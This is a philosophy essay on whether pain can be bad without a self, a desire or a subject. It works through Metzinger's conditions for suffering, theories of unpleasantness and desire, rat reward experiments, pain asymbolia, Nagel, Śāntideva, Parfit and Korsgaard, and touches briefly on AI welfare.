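He is more definite about welfare than he was in 2021, when he said it wasn't clear whether systems that met his four conditions would have welfare we should care about for their own sake. He now says that systems that can suffer are welfare subjects. He also endorses Moret's argument that advanced AI systems will plausibly count as welfare subjects on all three major theories of well-being.

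His emphasis has changed too. He cites the 2021 paper but doesn't repeat its call for a ban. He now thinks the most immediate danger is that many people will believe machines are conscious when they very likely aren't, which he calls "social hallucinations". As one remedy, he suggests prohibiting language models from calling themselves "I".

Metzinger takes Moret's argument to show that AI systems can be harmed in a way that matters to them, "as the self-model theory explains". But on one of the major theories of wellbeing, a being's life goes worse when its desires are frustrated, and it isn't obvious that having desires requires a conscious self-model. If a being without such a model can be harmed, ownership isn't necessary for harm, even if it is necessary for suffering.

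### Is it only a matter of definition?

Metzinger writes that any system that fails one of his conditions is "by definition" unable to suffer. He can define the word that way, but then saying that the sea animal doesn't suffer means only that its pain falls outside his definition. That pain might be just as bad as pain that meets it.

He doesn't always keep to the definition. Near the start of the same paper, he defines "negative phenomenology" as any experience that a conscious system would avoid if it had a choice, with no mention of a self. Later he says that blocking any one of the four conditions would prevent negative phenomenology. That doesn't follow, because a system without a self-model wouldn't suffer in his sense but might still have experiences it would avoid if it could. Edelman is also less strict at one point, saying that suffering may result when a system is averse to its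 state and can't act on the aversion. The sea animal might well suffer by that standard.

Metzinger's definition does pick out a real difference, one most people know from experience, between being caught up in a bad mood and noticing the mood and waiting for it to pass. He also presents the four conditions as a working concept for researchers to test and improve. Still, Fink's warning about chocolate applies here. In human beings, bad experiences almost always feel like one's own, but ownership may simply accompany suffering in creatures like us rather than be part of what makes an experience suffering.

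Whether the objection succeeds depends largely on what "negative valence" means. Metzinger speaks of states that represent a negative value, and a state could do that without feeling like anything, as a dashboard warning light does. Perhaps a state starts to feel bad only when it becomes part of a self-model. If so, the sea animal is impossible as described, because any creature whose pain feels bad must have a self-model. This would be a good answer to the objection, but it is a large claim about how minds work, and Metzinger's survey of meditators doesn't support it.

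The alternative is that a state can feel bad without belonging to a self-model. In that case, the sea animal's pain feels bad even though Metzinger doesn't call it suffering. Anyone who thinks pain is bad because of how it feels will see no reason to care less about this pain. To justify the red line, Metzinger would have to add that a bad feeling does no harm unless the being experiences it as its own. His best argument is that harm has to matter to someone, and that things can matter only to a being with some experience of itself. A critic can answer that pain matters to any creature it hurts, whether or not the creature has any experience of itself.

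### How much of a self is enough?

Newborn babies don't know that they exist, but few people doubt that they can suffer. Metzinger's second condition requires much less than self-knowledge, so newborns aren't a clear counterexample to it. In *Two Principles for Robot Ethics*, he would give moral consideration to any system that can have a conscious self-model, "however rudimentary", even without language or concepts. In 2021 he traced the feeling of ownership to the very basic experience of being a body in a particular place and time. He says a robot could meet all four conditions even if it couldn't control its attention, reason with symbols or understand other minds.

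So a newborn can suffer, in Metzinger's sense, if it feels its body and feels the pain as being in that body. The same is true of a fish, if fish are conscious. Simple animals would probably also meet the transparency condition, because recognising a model as a model takes extra processing, which Metzinger thinks was rarely useful enough to evolve.

This answers the objection about newborns, but it also means the condition excludes very few animals. Any conscious creature that feels where its body is could meet it, including many that people would say have no self. The sea animal would fail it only if it were in pain without feeling the pain anywhere in a body of its own.

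Metzinger is also unclear about how much of a self-model suffering requires. He wants to protect beings with even a rudimentary self-model, but he also says that a conscious system without a "coherent" one can't suffer. A newborn's self-model could be rudimentary and not yet coherent, and he gives no test for such cases. If we took the baby's pain as proof that its self-model is good enough, anything that feels pain would meet the condition, and we could no longer use it to work out which beings can suffer.

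### Terror with nobody there

Some drug users say they felt terror after their sense of self had gone. If they are right, bad feelings don't always need a self that owns them.

Metzinger has a good reply to at least some of these reports. *Suffering* (Metzinger, 2016) names loss of control and disintegration of the self as two marks of suffering. An organism normally relies on its self-model to track whether it is intact, so the model's sudden collapse is a sign of great danger. Someone whose self is falling apart still has enough of a self to be terrified. This fits Pollan's account, since he could still wonder about death during his terror.

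Metzinger's view that states feel bad only when they belong to a self-model doesn't fit so well with Lindström's interviewee, who described fear with nobody there to feel it. Metzinger could say that this person misremembered an earlier fear and a later emptiness as simultaneous. Or he could accept the description and deny that the fear was suffering. He already allows that in some selfless states preferences might be frustrated without being anyone's "subjective" preferences. But if he accepts that the fear felt bad, he can't also hold that feeling bad requires a self-model. The interviewee's description can't show that the fear was suffering, because two people could agree about everything the interviewee felt and still disagree about whether to call it suffering.

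Other evidence seems to favour Metzinger. Some people describe bliss when the self disappears, and Buddhists have long taught that giving up the idea of a self ends suffering. But a calm meditator may have stopped finding her sensations unpleasant as well as stopped experiencing them as hers, so her calm doesn't show that ownership made the difference. A better test case would be someone whose pain felt just as bad as before but no longer felt like their own. The patient with depersonalisation whose chest pains seemed to belong to somebody else may be the nearest example, but we can't tell from the patient's remark how bad the pains felt.

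## Can anything feel bad to a being that wants nothing?

Suppose someone burns her hand on a hot pan. The burn feels horrible, and she wants it to stop. It might feel horrible because she wants it to stop, or it might feel just as horrible if she wanted nothing. On the first view, nothing can feel bad to a being without desires, so the sea animal's pain must come with at least one goal, which is for the pain to stop. On the second, an animal could be in agony without having any goals.

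### Four accounts of a burnt hand

Bramble (2013) defends the view that an experience is unpleasant if and only if it contains a distinctive kind of feeling. On this view, the burn produces that feeling along with the heat and the throbbing, and the feeling makes the woman want it to stop. A creature with no desires could have the same feeling, just as it could see blue.

The usual objection is that unpleasant experiences don't seem to have a feeling in common. A burn, an itch and a wave of nausea are all unpleasant, but they feel very different. Heathwood (2007), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, adds that this view doesn't explain why pleasure and pain are opposites. Middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo are different sensations, but they aren't opposites. Another objection matters more for the sea animal. If unpleasantness is just one more quality, a person could presumably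 have it and not mind it at all, and then it is hard to see why we should say that she feels bad.

Heathwood thinks the burn is unpleasant because the woman wants not to be feeling it. He defines a sensation as unpleasant at a given time if and only if whoever is feeling it wants, at that time and for its own sake, not to be feeling that particular sensation. He works out the details from cases of pleasure. Someone who cleans a wound with alcohol may want it to sting, because the sting shows the alcohol is working. That doesn't make the sting pleasant, so only wanting a sensation for its own sake counts. Someone else may long to taste a cereal he loved as a child and then find it far too sweet. He wanted a taste of that kind, but he doesn't want this one now that he has it, so the desire has to be about the particular sensation.

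Heathwood, like Fink, distinguishes unpleasantness from pain, and his definition covers only unpleasantness. He thinks unpleasantness is what matters morally. He imagines a torturer who avoids causing pain but makes her victims wear itchy jumpers, feeds them rotten food and holds their heads under water. Nobody would excuse her on the grounds that none of this was, strictly speaking, painful.

On this theory, nothing can feel bad to a being without desires. But Heathwood uses "desire" to mean only being for something, or giving it a mental "thumbs up", and people can want things to be as they already are. A desire in this sense doesn't require a plan or any idea of how to get what one wants. Heathwood sees no good reason to deny such desires to the animals that we think feel pain. We are as ready to say that a rat ran to the trap because it wanted the cheese as we are to say that the trap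 hurt it.

On a theory like Heathwood's, a sensation is unpleasant because the person feeling it wants it to stop. The philosopher Stuart Rachels objects that most people would say they want a pain to stop because it is unpleasant, which on this theory means that they want it to stop because they want it to stop. Heathwood replies that someone can want to avoid a burn beforehand because they know they will want it to stop once they feel it. He admits that his explanation is less intuitive during the burn itself, when he has to say that the feeling is unpleasant because the person wants it to stop. He thinks this is acceptable in a theory that explains what unpleasant sensations have in common. His examples, a massage and a peach, make the problem look small because it is easy to believe that neither would be pleasant to someone who didn't want it, but it is harder to believe that a severe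 burn is neutral until someone wants it to stop.

Colin Klein thinks that pain is a command from the body to protect the injured part, which for the woman is her burned hand. According to a review of *What the Body Commands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that suffering is a response to pain rather than a feature of it, so pain doesn't have to hurt. In a blog post, *Imperativism*, he writes that pain matters to us because we care so deeply about our bodies. A being that cared about nothing could therefore be in pain, but the pain apparently wouldn't hurt. Gottlieb and Fischer (2024) write in *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism* that Klein explains painfulness by a further, higher-order command. Whether a being without desires could have such a command depends on how much commands differ from desires.

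That difference is very small in a related theory. Barlassina and Khan Hayward argue in *More of me! Less of me!* that an unpleasant experience is a command directed at itself. The burn feels bad because the experience commands "Less of this!", where "this" is the experience and not the hand. The woman doesn't need a separate desire for the burn to feel bad, so a creature with no other wants could feel bad too. But its pain would contain a command that the pain lessen, which is very close to what Heathwood calls a desire.

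On the fourth account, the burn feels bad because the experience represents something as bad. A blog post, *Pleasure and Desire*, proposes that displeasure represents "adaptive disvalue", roughly, that something is harmful to the organism. This seems to allow pain without desire, because representing something as bad is different from wanting it to stop. But the post also says that pleasure can be unconscious, as when the gut signals to the brain that it has received sugar or fat. So representing value isn't enough for feeling. A defender of this account has to explain what else makes a representation of harm hurt, and may end up adding a felt quality or an urge to be rid of the pain.

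### Does wanting depend on feeling?

Heathwood explains feeling bad in terms of wanting. Smithies does the reverse in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, explaining wanting in terms of feeling. He develops a suggestion by Galen Strawson, who thinks that desire has more to do with being pleased or unhappy about how things turn out than with action. Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground and intensely interested in the weather. They hope for sunshine, but they can't act at all and aren't even disposed to try.

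Smithies first argues that wanting isn't enough for pleasure. In his example, Barbara is watching a sport she used to love. She wants to keep watching and knows that she is watching, but she is depressed and feels nothing. If pleasure were just wanting something and believing you have it, she would be enjoying herself. Smithies concludes that pleasure is a basic attitude, not a combination of desire and belief. Heathwood could reply that Barbara keeps watching in the hope that she will start to enjoy it, so she doesn't want the present experience for its own sake. The example is therefore weaker against Heathwood's account of sensations than against his broader account of being pleased.

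Smithies then defines wanting something as feeling pleasure when one imagines it or displeasure when one imagines its absence, or being disposed to feel these things. On this view, the woman wants her burn to stop hurting because imagining relief pleases her and imagining the pain continuing distresses her. Smithies refers to imagining rather than believing because some desires disappear once people learn whether they will get what they want.

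One argument for this theory is that desires give people reasons to act, and being driven to do something doesn't. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who turns on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear anything and gets nothing out of it. His compulsion explains what he does, but it gives him no reason to do it. Smithies thinks the man takes no pleasure in the thought of the radio being on, and so doesn't really want it on. A second argument uses David Lewis's "madman", whose pain feels like ours but has very different effects. Smithies imagines him holding his hand over a flame, with the pain driving him to keep it there. Smithies says the madman still wants the pain to stop, even though everything he does prolongs it.

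The theory has odd consequences. Fred Feldman objects that someone might want to do his duty without taking any pleasure in it, or even in the thought of it. Smithies answers that such a person doesn't want to do his duty and does it only because he believes it is right. That answer fits a reluctant taxpayer more naturally than someone who has devoted her life to a cause that stopped moving her long ago.

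Smithies's theory allows for the sea animal. Wanting requires imagining that things could be otherwise, and he thinks some primitive creatures may feel pleasure or displeasure without being able to imagine this. Such creatures would have likes and dislikes but no desires. In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, he grants that some might also have no capacity for motivation. His theory would also explain how pain could be aversive in individuals with no desires, as McMahan describes.

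Heathwood and Smithies can't both be right about whether feeling or wanting comes first, because each would then depend on the other. But they disagree less about the sea animal than it seems, because on both views it is against its pain. Smithies thinks displeasure is a negative attitude towards whatever one is displeased about, so an animal that dislikes its pain is already against it. Heathwood would call this attitude a desire, and Smithies would not. Their real disagreement is about whether the pain feels bad because the animal is against it.

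### Rats that chase what hurts them

Neuroscientists' distinction between wanting and liking seems relevant here. In the 1980s, most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Kent Berridge did too, until his own studies of rats changed his mind, as he recounts in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*.

To measure enjoyment separately from the motivation to eat, the experimenters in those studies put a taste directly into a rat's mouth and watched how it reacted. Rats lick their lips at sugar, and they shake their heads and wipe their mouths at tastes they seem to find disgusting. When researchers deplete a rat's dopamine, it shows little interest in food and may starve unless fed, but it still licks its lips when it gets sugar. When they raise a rat's dopamine with amphetamine, it runs faster towards sugary food but licks its lips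 no more than before. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, which reviews this research, reports that changing dopamine doesn't reliably change signs of pleasure in people either.

A more dramatic experiment used a metal rod that gave rats an electric shock. The researchers made cells in the central amygdala, a region deep in the brain, sensitive to light, and switched on a laser whenever the rat encountered the rod. The rats kept going back to touch and nibble the rod despite repeated shocks. *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* presents this as perhaps the strongest demonstration so far of "wanting" without any "liking". The laser alone doesn't explain the attraction, because the rats weren't drawn to a similar rod that came with the laser but gave no shock. A follow-up, *Wanting what hurts*, found the same attraction when the researchers stimulated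 only one type of dopamine-sensitive cell, in rats that wouldn't work for the laser by itself. One explanation is that the stimulation makes the animal intensely attracted to whatever has just activated its emotional circuits, even if it was unpleasant.

These experiments give strong evidence that the brain can produce a pull towards something without signs of pleasure, and signs of pleasure without much of a pull. Chalmers uses this distinction to argue that his Vulcans could be motivated without ever feeling good or bad. Smithies discusses only Berridge's experiments with food, in which rats with raised dopamine even ate food they seemed to find disgusting. He accepts the results but compares the rats to the man with the radios, because he thinks being driven to eat the food gives them no reason to eat it. If he is right, the rats show motivation without pleasure, but not desire without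 pleasure.

It is much less clear that the experiments show feeling without desire. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson put "wanting" in quotation marks because they mean an urge that cues for reward can trigger. They distinguish it from ordinary wanting, which has a definite goal. Heathwood's notion of desire differs from both. A rat without dopamine doesn't seek out sugar, but it might still be glad of the taste in its mouth, and Heathwood would count that as wanting it. The shock experiment doesn't separate feeling bad from wanting the feeling to stop either. A rat can be drawn to a rod and still want the shock to stop, much as a smoker can want a cigarette and hate the cough.

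The signs of pleasure are also distinct from pleasure itself. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* notes that rats whose brainstems are cut off from the rest of the brain still make the usual facial expressions in response to sweet tastes, as do babies born without most of the forebrain. Either these rats and babies feel pleasure, or the expressions can occur without it. Another measure of pleasure is the length of the bursts in which rats lick sugar water. Drugs that block dopamine shorten these bursts, just as diluting the sugar does. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* treats this as an unresolved conflict with the studies of facial reactions. Defenders of those studies reply in *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* that licking is voluntary, so it depends on motivation as well as enjoyment.

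### Pain that doesn't bother anyone

Pain asymbolia, Fink's example of pain that isn't unpleasant, might show more directly how feeling is related to wanting. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel first described it in 1928, and *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) re-examines the case reports. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues identified six patients who met strict criteria for it. The researchers squeezed the patients' tendons, applied painful heat, and threatened them with slaps and needles to the eyes. The patients hardly flinched, and none got angry with the doctors.

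Berthier and colleagues also gave three of the patients electric shocks of increasing strength. The patients first called the shocks painful at an average of 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five people without the condition. But the gap between the first painful shock and the first intolerable one was more than 600% larger for the patients. They seemed to recognise pain at roughly the usual point but not mind it. A patient in an earlier report said that a stimulus "hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me".

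Griffith and Kind doubt that these asymbolic patients were in pain. Many also had trouble understanding language, and in one group of ten, five recovered from the asymbolia and the language trouble together. Doctors sometimes asked leading questions, such as "Did that hurt?" One woman said it did, but she didn't know what it was and wondered whether it was her heart. Two patients in another report remembered someone inflicting pain on them but said they hadn't felt it. These are good reasons not to base a theory of pain on a few quotations, but some asymbolic patients may still feel pain. A few had little or no trouble with language, and people with such a strange experience might well struggle to describe it.

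Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, thinks that the patients do feel pain but have lost the general capacity to care about their bodies. This fits their indifference to a needle approaching an eye, before it had caused any pain. It also fits Klein's own experience before an operation, when an injection left him not caring much about anything, including the surgery and the long recovery to come. Patients on morphine often say that their pain is still there but no longer bothers them, and the woman who told her surgeon the same thing over tea may have meant something similar.

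These people describe pain that they don't mind. A being that felt bad but wanted nothing would have pain that felt as bad as ever, without wishing it to stop. Asymbolia patients smile, joke and offer the doctor the other hand, so it is simpler to suppose that they have lost both the unpleasantness and the wish for the pain to stop. We could suppose instead that their pain is as unpleasant as anyone's and that they don't care, but it is hard to see what reason we would have for saying that they feel awful. All four accounts can accommodate the loss of both, so we can't learn from asymbolia which of the two explains the other.

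### Does an urge need a self?

If the sea animal's pain does include a want, that want may not be about the animal. Heathwood sometimes says that the subject wants not to be feeling the sensation, which mentions the subject, but the want in his definition is only that the sensation not be occurring. A creature could want this without any thought of being the one who has the sensation, as someone half asleep turns from a bright light without thinking about whose eyes it is hurting. The command "Less of this!" doesn't mention a self either.

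Even so, the urge is tied to the animal that has it. If two sea animals side by side have exactly similar pains and only the first animal's pain stops, only the first animal's urge is satisfied, though neither animal has any idea which one it is. A thermostat is similarly tied to one room without containing any record of which room it is in. So the urge is observer-centred only in what would satisfy it, not in anything the animal has in mind. Metzinger would add that the animal must experience the urge as its own before it can suffer, but this further condition on suffering doesn't follow from having the urge.

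The urge may not require an idea of the pain being absent. Heathwood treats aversion as wanting something not to be the case. An animal that remembers and expects nothing may be unable to represent a moment without pain, but it could still be averse to what it feels now. This aversion would have to be more than a movement. A reflex can pull a hand off a hot pan before the pain begins, and the Weather Watchers can hate the rain without moving.

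Wilcox (2017), in *The Agency Account of Moral Status*, argues that sentient beings must have desires and that they can also form and act on reasons. He concludes that every sentient being is an agent, with an interest in liberty and in staying alive as well as in avoiding pain. That may be true of dogs and rats, which have beliefs about where things are and what will happen. But a momentary aversion doesn't imply agency or an interest in liberty or staying alive. An animal can feel an urge for its pain to stop without believing that anything would help, and a painless death would satisfy that urge as completely as a cure.

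### Which combinations are possible?

A being can have the sensation of pain without minding it, and asymbolia may be a real example. A being can also feel pulled towards things without feeling good or bad about them, though Smithies would deny that it wants them. And it can hate a pain that it does nothing to escape, as Lewis's madman does, unless wanting something is nothing more than being disposed to pursue it.

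The sea animal is possible too, as long as having no goals means having no plans, hopes or thoughts of anything better. Heathwood would say it has one desire, and Smithies would say it has a dislike but no desires. The comparison of five cases has "no" under goals about itself for this animal, which is right if a goal has to involve some idea of oneself or of a different state. If being against one's present feeling counts as a goal, the entry should be "yes" for as long as the pain lasts.

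It is unclear whether an animal could feel terrible without being averse to the feeling in any way. Bramble's account and the view that pain represents something as bad both seem to allow it. But without any aversion, it is hard to say what would be left of feeling terrible. None of the rats or patients clearly fits this description, and we can't settle the question by imagining such a case, because anyone who imagines a terrible pain is likely to imagine wanting it to stop.

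## Can pain be bad without being bad for someone?

The sea animal's pain may be bad for the animal, or it may simply be bad, whether or not it makes anyone's life worse. The difference rarely matters in practice, because ordinary pains make life worse for the people and animals who feel them. It matters when a pain has no subject, or when its subject has so little else in its life that we may doubt whether anything can be good or bad for it.

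### Nagel's burn ward

Nagel imagines a man in hospital with severe burns after a fire. The man understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why the groaning man in the next bed has a reason to take one too. But he asks why his neighbour's pain should give him any reason to want his neighbour to have one. Nagel thinks this question is crazy, because the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the man's own, and that gives him a reason to want it relieved.

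Nagel considers three possibilities: that pain isn't bad at all, that it is bad only for the one who has it, and that it is simply bad. If it weren't bad at all, there would be no reason not to put your hand on a hot stove. If it were bad only for the one who has it, I would have a reason to take an aspirin for my headache, but there would be no reason for me to have one. Nagel finds this very peculiar and concludes that pain is simply bad, meaning that it gives everyone a reason to want it to stop (an "agent-neutral" reason). He admits that because he finds this self-evident, he has trouble finding anything more certain to support it.

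Nagel (1986), in *The View from Nowhere*, gives an argument that bears directly on the sea animal. Someone in pain wants to be rid of it without reflecting, and this desire "has only the pain as its object". Nagel thinks he could lose all idea of being one person among others and still immediately grasp how bad his pain was. So when other people judge that a pain ought to stop, no matter whose it is, they leave out nothing essential to how it seems to the sufferer. Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, calls this the Argument from Dissociation.

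Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that Nagel moves too quickly from the awfulness of pain to a reason for everyone. Even if your pain is as awful as mine, its awfulness may give a reason only to you. Carlson is right that Nagel hasn't proved otherwise, but Nagel doesn't claim to have a proof. He thinks that someone who sees no reason to help the man in the next bed is being unreasonable, though not inconsistent.

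Even if Nagel is right, it doesn't follow that a pain can be bad without being bad for someone. Everyone may have a reason to want the neighbour's pain to stop precisely because it is bad for the neighbour. The Argument from Dissociation supports the claim that a sufferer doesn't need a sense of self for its pain to be bad. That is a good reason to think the sea animal's pain matters, but there is still an animal feeling it. Nagel's evidence also depends on what sufferers want. He points out that anyone with a burn acutely wants to be rid of the pain, without having to learn to want this. We would have no such evidence about a creature that wasn't averse to its pain in any way.

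### Suffering that belongs to nobody

The Buddhist philosopher Śāntideva went further and argued that no suffering belongs to anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he lived between the late seventh and the mid-eighth century. His poem the *Bodhicaryāvatāra* is a guide for bodhisattvas, people who seek awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings.

Śāntideva says that a person is a series of moments and a collection of parts, and that such things are unreal, like an army. An early commentator on the poem, Prajñākaramati, explains that there is no queue of ants apart from the ants. On this view, nobody exists to own suffering, so I can't justify preventing only some of it on the grounds that it is mine. I should prevent it all, simply because it is suffering. If someone asks why we should prevent suffering at all, Śāntideva replies that nobody disputes that we should.

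*The Śāntideva Passage* (Priest, Garfield and Jenkins, 2014) explains that this argument seems to rely on the metaphysics of the Abhidharma, a Buddhist tradition in which only momentary events are ultimately real. On this view, a pain is one of these events, while a person is just a convenient way of grouping them. But Śāntideva belonged to the Madhyamaka school, which holds that nothing is ultimately real, including pain. If existing only by convention were a reason to disregard persons, it would also be a reason to disregard suffering.

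He may not have meant the argument this way, or made it at all. Priest and colleagues describe two other ways to read the passage, as a meditation exercise that helps people care about others, or as an argument that favouring oneself is arbitrary because everyone's suffering is bad in the same way. They also report that a later editor probably added the verses on ownerless suffering. An older, shorter version of the poem compares living beings to parts of one body, in which the hand protects the foot. Still, the argument in the later verses is worth considering whoever wrote it.

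The scholar Paul Williams objects that selfishness doesn't require a metaphysical self. People can put themselves first as long as they can tell themselves apart from others. He thinks Śāntideva could rule this out only by denying that there are persons even in the everyday sense, which would leave nobody to become a bodhisattva and nobody to help. Williams also thinks that the idea of a pain without a subject is incoherent.

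Barbra Clayton has a good reply to the point about Archibald. She compares Śāntideva's argument to arguments against discrimination, in which being able to tell two people apart doesn't justify treating one of them worse. Someone who favours himself has to point to a difference that matters. Wetlesen (2002), in *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?*, replies instead by questioning Williams's assumption that the everyday concept of a person must be individualistic. On a broader concept, other people could be part of oneself.

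*The Reality of Altruism* (Siderits 2000) also defends Śāntideva against Williams. *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?* (Harris 2011) sets out Siderits's version of the argument. Persons are not ultimately real, but pains are, so pains exist without owners. Either these ownerless pains are bad, or no pain is ultimately bad, including one's own. The second option is absurd, so ownerless pains are bad. On this account, thinking of ourselves as persons is a useful habit because it helps us prevent pain. For example, I am better placed than anyone else to stop my gums from hurting next year. But the habit gives me no reason to favour myself when I could prevent more pain by helping someone else.

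Harris doubts that we can rely on everyone's agreement that suffering is bad once we deny that there are people who suffer. Most of us think we should relieve suffering and may give our own welfare some priority. Śāntideva uses the unreality of the self to reject the second belief but keeps the first, though both may depend on believing in persons. If the everyday connection between me now and me next year matters enough to justify preventing my future pain, it also seems to justify favouring myself. If it doesn't matter, we need a new reason to prevent anyone's future pain.

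Harris tests whether we have any intuitions about ownerless suffering by imagining a world in which suffering exists only in isolated flashes, unconnected to any other mental event. He says he has no intuition that we ought to remove this suffering. He considers the suggestion that pain is bad only when someone interprets it as bad, as a marathon runner may relish exhaustion that others would hate, but he finds this hard to believe about root canal surgery without an anaesthetic. So he allows that the flashes might feel terrible, but doubts that anyone would have to do anything about them.

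Harris is right that Śāntideva can't settle the matter by appealing to common opinion, because few people have a view about such flashes of pain. But anyone who thinks pain is bad because of how it feels can answer that the flashes are bad, since each would feel as bad as the same moment in someone's life. The sea animal's pain is almost such a flash, because the animal has no memories or expectations to connect it to. Yet people who have no reaction to the flashes may well feel sorry for the animal. Perhaps there is something there to feel sorry for, or perhaps an animal is just easier to picture.

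### Parfit on whose pain it is

Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion without denying that persons exist. He defended reductionism about persons, the view that a person's continued existence just consists in more particular facts, such as the links between experiences and later memories of them, or between intentions and the acts that carry them out. On this view, we could in principle describe all these facts without mentioning the person. Parfit argued that if reductionism is true, it becomes more plausible to care more about the quality of experiences and less about whose they are.

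Most people accept a painful operation on a child that will spare the same person worse pain as an adult, but they object to hurting one child to spare a different person. If a life is unified only by connections that can be strong or weak, the difference between these cases is less deep than it looks. This gives some support to impersonal value but doesn't prove it. Parfit was cautious about how much follows. According to Harris, he thought one could reasonably conclude either that we have no special reason to care about our own futures or that the connections still justify some special concern.

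Harris (2018) discusses an objection by Susan Wolf, who argues that nothing about what we should value follows from reductionism. People care about their friends and children as persons, and that care isn't based on a theory about what persons are made of. Learning that a friend consists of connected experiences and a body needn't make anyone care less about the friend and more about the experiences. Harris thinks this objection is probably effective against Parfit and also applies to Śāntideva, but that Buddhist claims about impermanence and suffering provide a reply.

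Wolf's objection seems right about friends, but it can't explain why the sea animal's pain would matter, because the animal has no projects or relationships for anyone to value. If its pain matters, that must be because of how the pain feels or because there is an animal that it hurts. Parfit's reductionism also barely changes how we should see the sea animal, which has hardly any of the connections that make up a person's life. But if Parfit is right, a moment of our own pain is more like the sea animal's than we thought.

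### Korsgaard's tethered value

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard denies that anything can be good or bad without being good or bad for someone, or important without being important to someone. In *Précis of fellow creatures*, she calls value "tethered" for this reason. She argues for the view at length in a 2025 manuscript, *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*.

Korsgaard argues mainly against the early twentieth-century philosopher G. E. Moore, who thought that some things are simply good. On his view, to say that something is good for me can mean only that it is a good thing and I have it, or that it is good that I have it. Korsgaard replies to the first suggestion that if a carrot were good in itself, and a creature benefited just by having good things, then a carrot would be good for a cat as well as for a rabbit. But carrots are good for rabbits because of what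 rabbits need. She replies that the second suggestion gets the explanation backwards, since it is good that I have friends because having friends is good for me.

She adds that a pleasure exists only as something someone feels, unlike a house, which exists whether or not anyone owns it. She concludes that goodness is a relation between a thing and a creature, not a property the thing has by itself.

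This is a strong argument against Moore, but it is less effective against someone who thinks pain is bad in itself. Carrots suit some creatures and not others, whereas agony seems bad for anything that feels it. A defender of impersonal value can also agree that every pain needs someone to feel it. She can say that the way pain feels makes it bad, and also makes it bad for whoever feels it. To rule this out, Korsgaard has to show that pain is bad because it is bad for someone, not just that the two always go together.

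Korsgaard agrees with Nagel that we have reasons to help others, and she still uses "simply good" to say that something is worth bringing about. But in an earlier response to Nagel, she argues that values are neither subjective nor objective and depend on relations between people. Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, objects to how she moves from one creature's good to reasons for everyone. He says other people can see that my goal makes sense for anyone in my situation and still have no reason to help me reach it. Carlson found much the same gap in Nagel's argument, so this problem doesn't favour either side.

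### What could be good for the sea animal?

Korsgaard takes her account of a creature's good from Aristotle. An organism's function is to survive and reproduce, and whatever helps it function well is functionally good for it. A plant has a good in this sense. Animals also feel some things as good or bad and act accordingly, and Korsgaard thinks this is how things came to be worth pursuing for their own sake. She thinks an animal's good is to function well. Pleasure is partly a way of perceiving that good, and it is also part of that good as long as the animal feels it on the right occasions.

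She also holds that the good must be good from the point of view of a self. She means that a creature's consciousness must work as a unified standpoint, not that the creature must be aware of being someone. In *Animal Selves and the Good*, Korsgaard says that animals have unified selves to different degrees, so the sea animal might have a very slight one. It is alive and can be injured, so its pain could be its way of perceiving something that really is bad for it.

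A creature that feels pain but can't do anything about it is a harder case for Korsgaard. A reader raised this case in a discussion of an interview with her by a writer called Erich, who suggested that she would count such a creature as a defective member of a kind that does act. This fits her view that infants are human beings at an early stage, not a different kind of being, and that people with severe mental disabilities are still human even though they lack an ability that humans normally have. On this view, a paralysed fish would still have a good, though it couldn't pursue it.

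But this answer doesn't work for a kind of creature that never acts. Such a creature isn't defective, because acting was never part of how it functions. Korsgaard could say that nothing is good or bad for it, however much pain it feels, or she could drop the requirement that feelings guide action. Dropping the requirement seems better, because it would be strange for a creature's agony to matter only if the creature can act.

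Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, argued that only beings with interests can have rights or be owed anything for their own sake, and that interests must come from wants of some kind. He included urges, unconscious drives and natural tendencies as well as conscious wishes. A building has none of these, so we can look after it only for the sake of people who care about it. The sea animal can have interests if its aversion to pain is an urge. If it only dislikes its pain, as Smithies might say, Feinberg may have to conclude that nobody could relieve the pain for the animal's sake. That is hard to believe, and it would be more natural to count dislike as a source of interests too.

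Tom Regan, a defender of animal rights, set a more demanding standard. He argued that an individual has inherent value, separate from the value of its experiences, if it is the "subject of a life". The table compares the sea animal with his requirements.

| What a subject of a life has | Does the sea animal have it? |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires | No beliefs, and at most a desire for the pain to stop |
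| Perception and memory | Perhaps perception, but no memory |
| A sense of the future, including its own | No |
| An emotional life, with pleasure and pain | It feels pain, but may have no other emotions |
| Preferences and an interest in its own welfare | Only if being averse to pain is enough |
| The ability to act on its desires and goals | No |
| An identity over time, in body and mind | It keeps the same body, but little connects its mental states |
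| A life that goes well or badly for it, whatever its use to others | Yes, if its pain is bad for it |

The sea animal clearly isn't a subject of a life. But Regan offered his criterion as sufficient for inherent value and left open whether a being that failed it might have inherent value too. The last item on the list, unlike the others, also depends on a judgment about value. We can find out whether an animal remembers things without making such a judgment, but we can't say whether its life goes badly for it until we know whether its pain is bad for it. And even if the animal has no inherent value, its pain might still be bad.

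### Matter that only feels pleasure

Nick Bostrom and others use "hedonium" to mean matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. If a block of it felt intense pleasure but had no aims, no sense of self and no body to look after, would its existence be good?

If pleasure is good in itself, a block of hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) would make the world better, and two blocks would be better than one. Someone who thinks that only pleasure is good must also accept that it would be better to replace every person and animal with hedonium, if this produced a better balance of pleasure over pain. Many people would rather give up the theory than accept this. But someone can believe in impersonal value without accepting the replacement. Nagel thinks pleasure is impersonally good but isn't a hedonist, so he can say that a world of hedonium would lack most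 of what is worth having, though he would still have to admit that the block was worth something.

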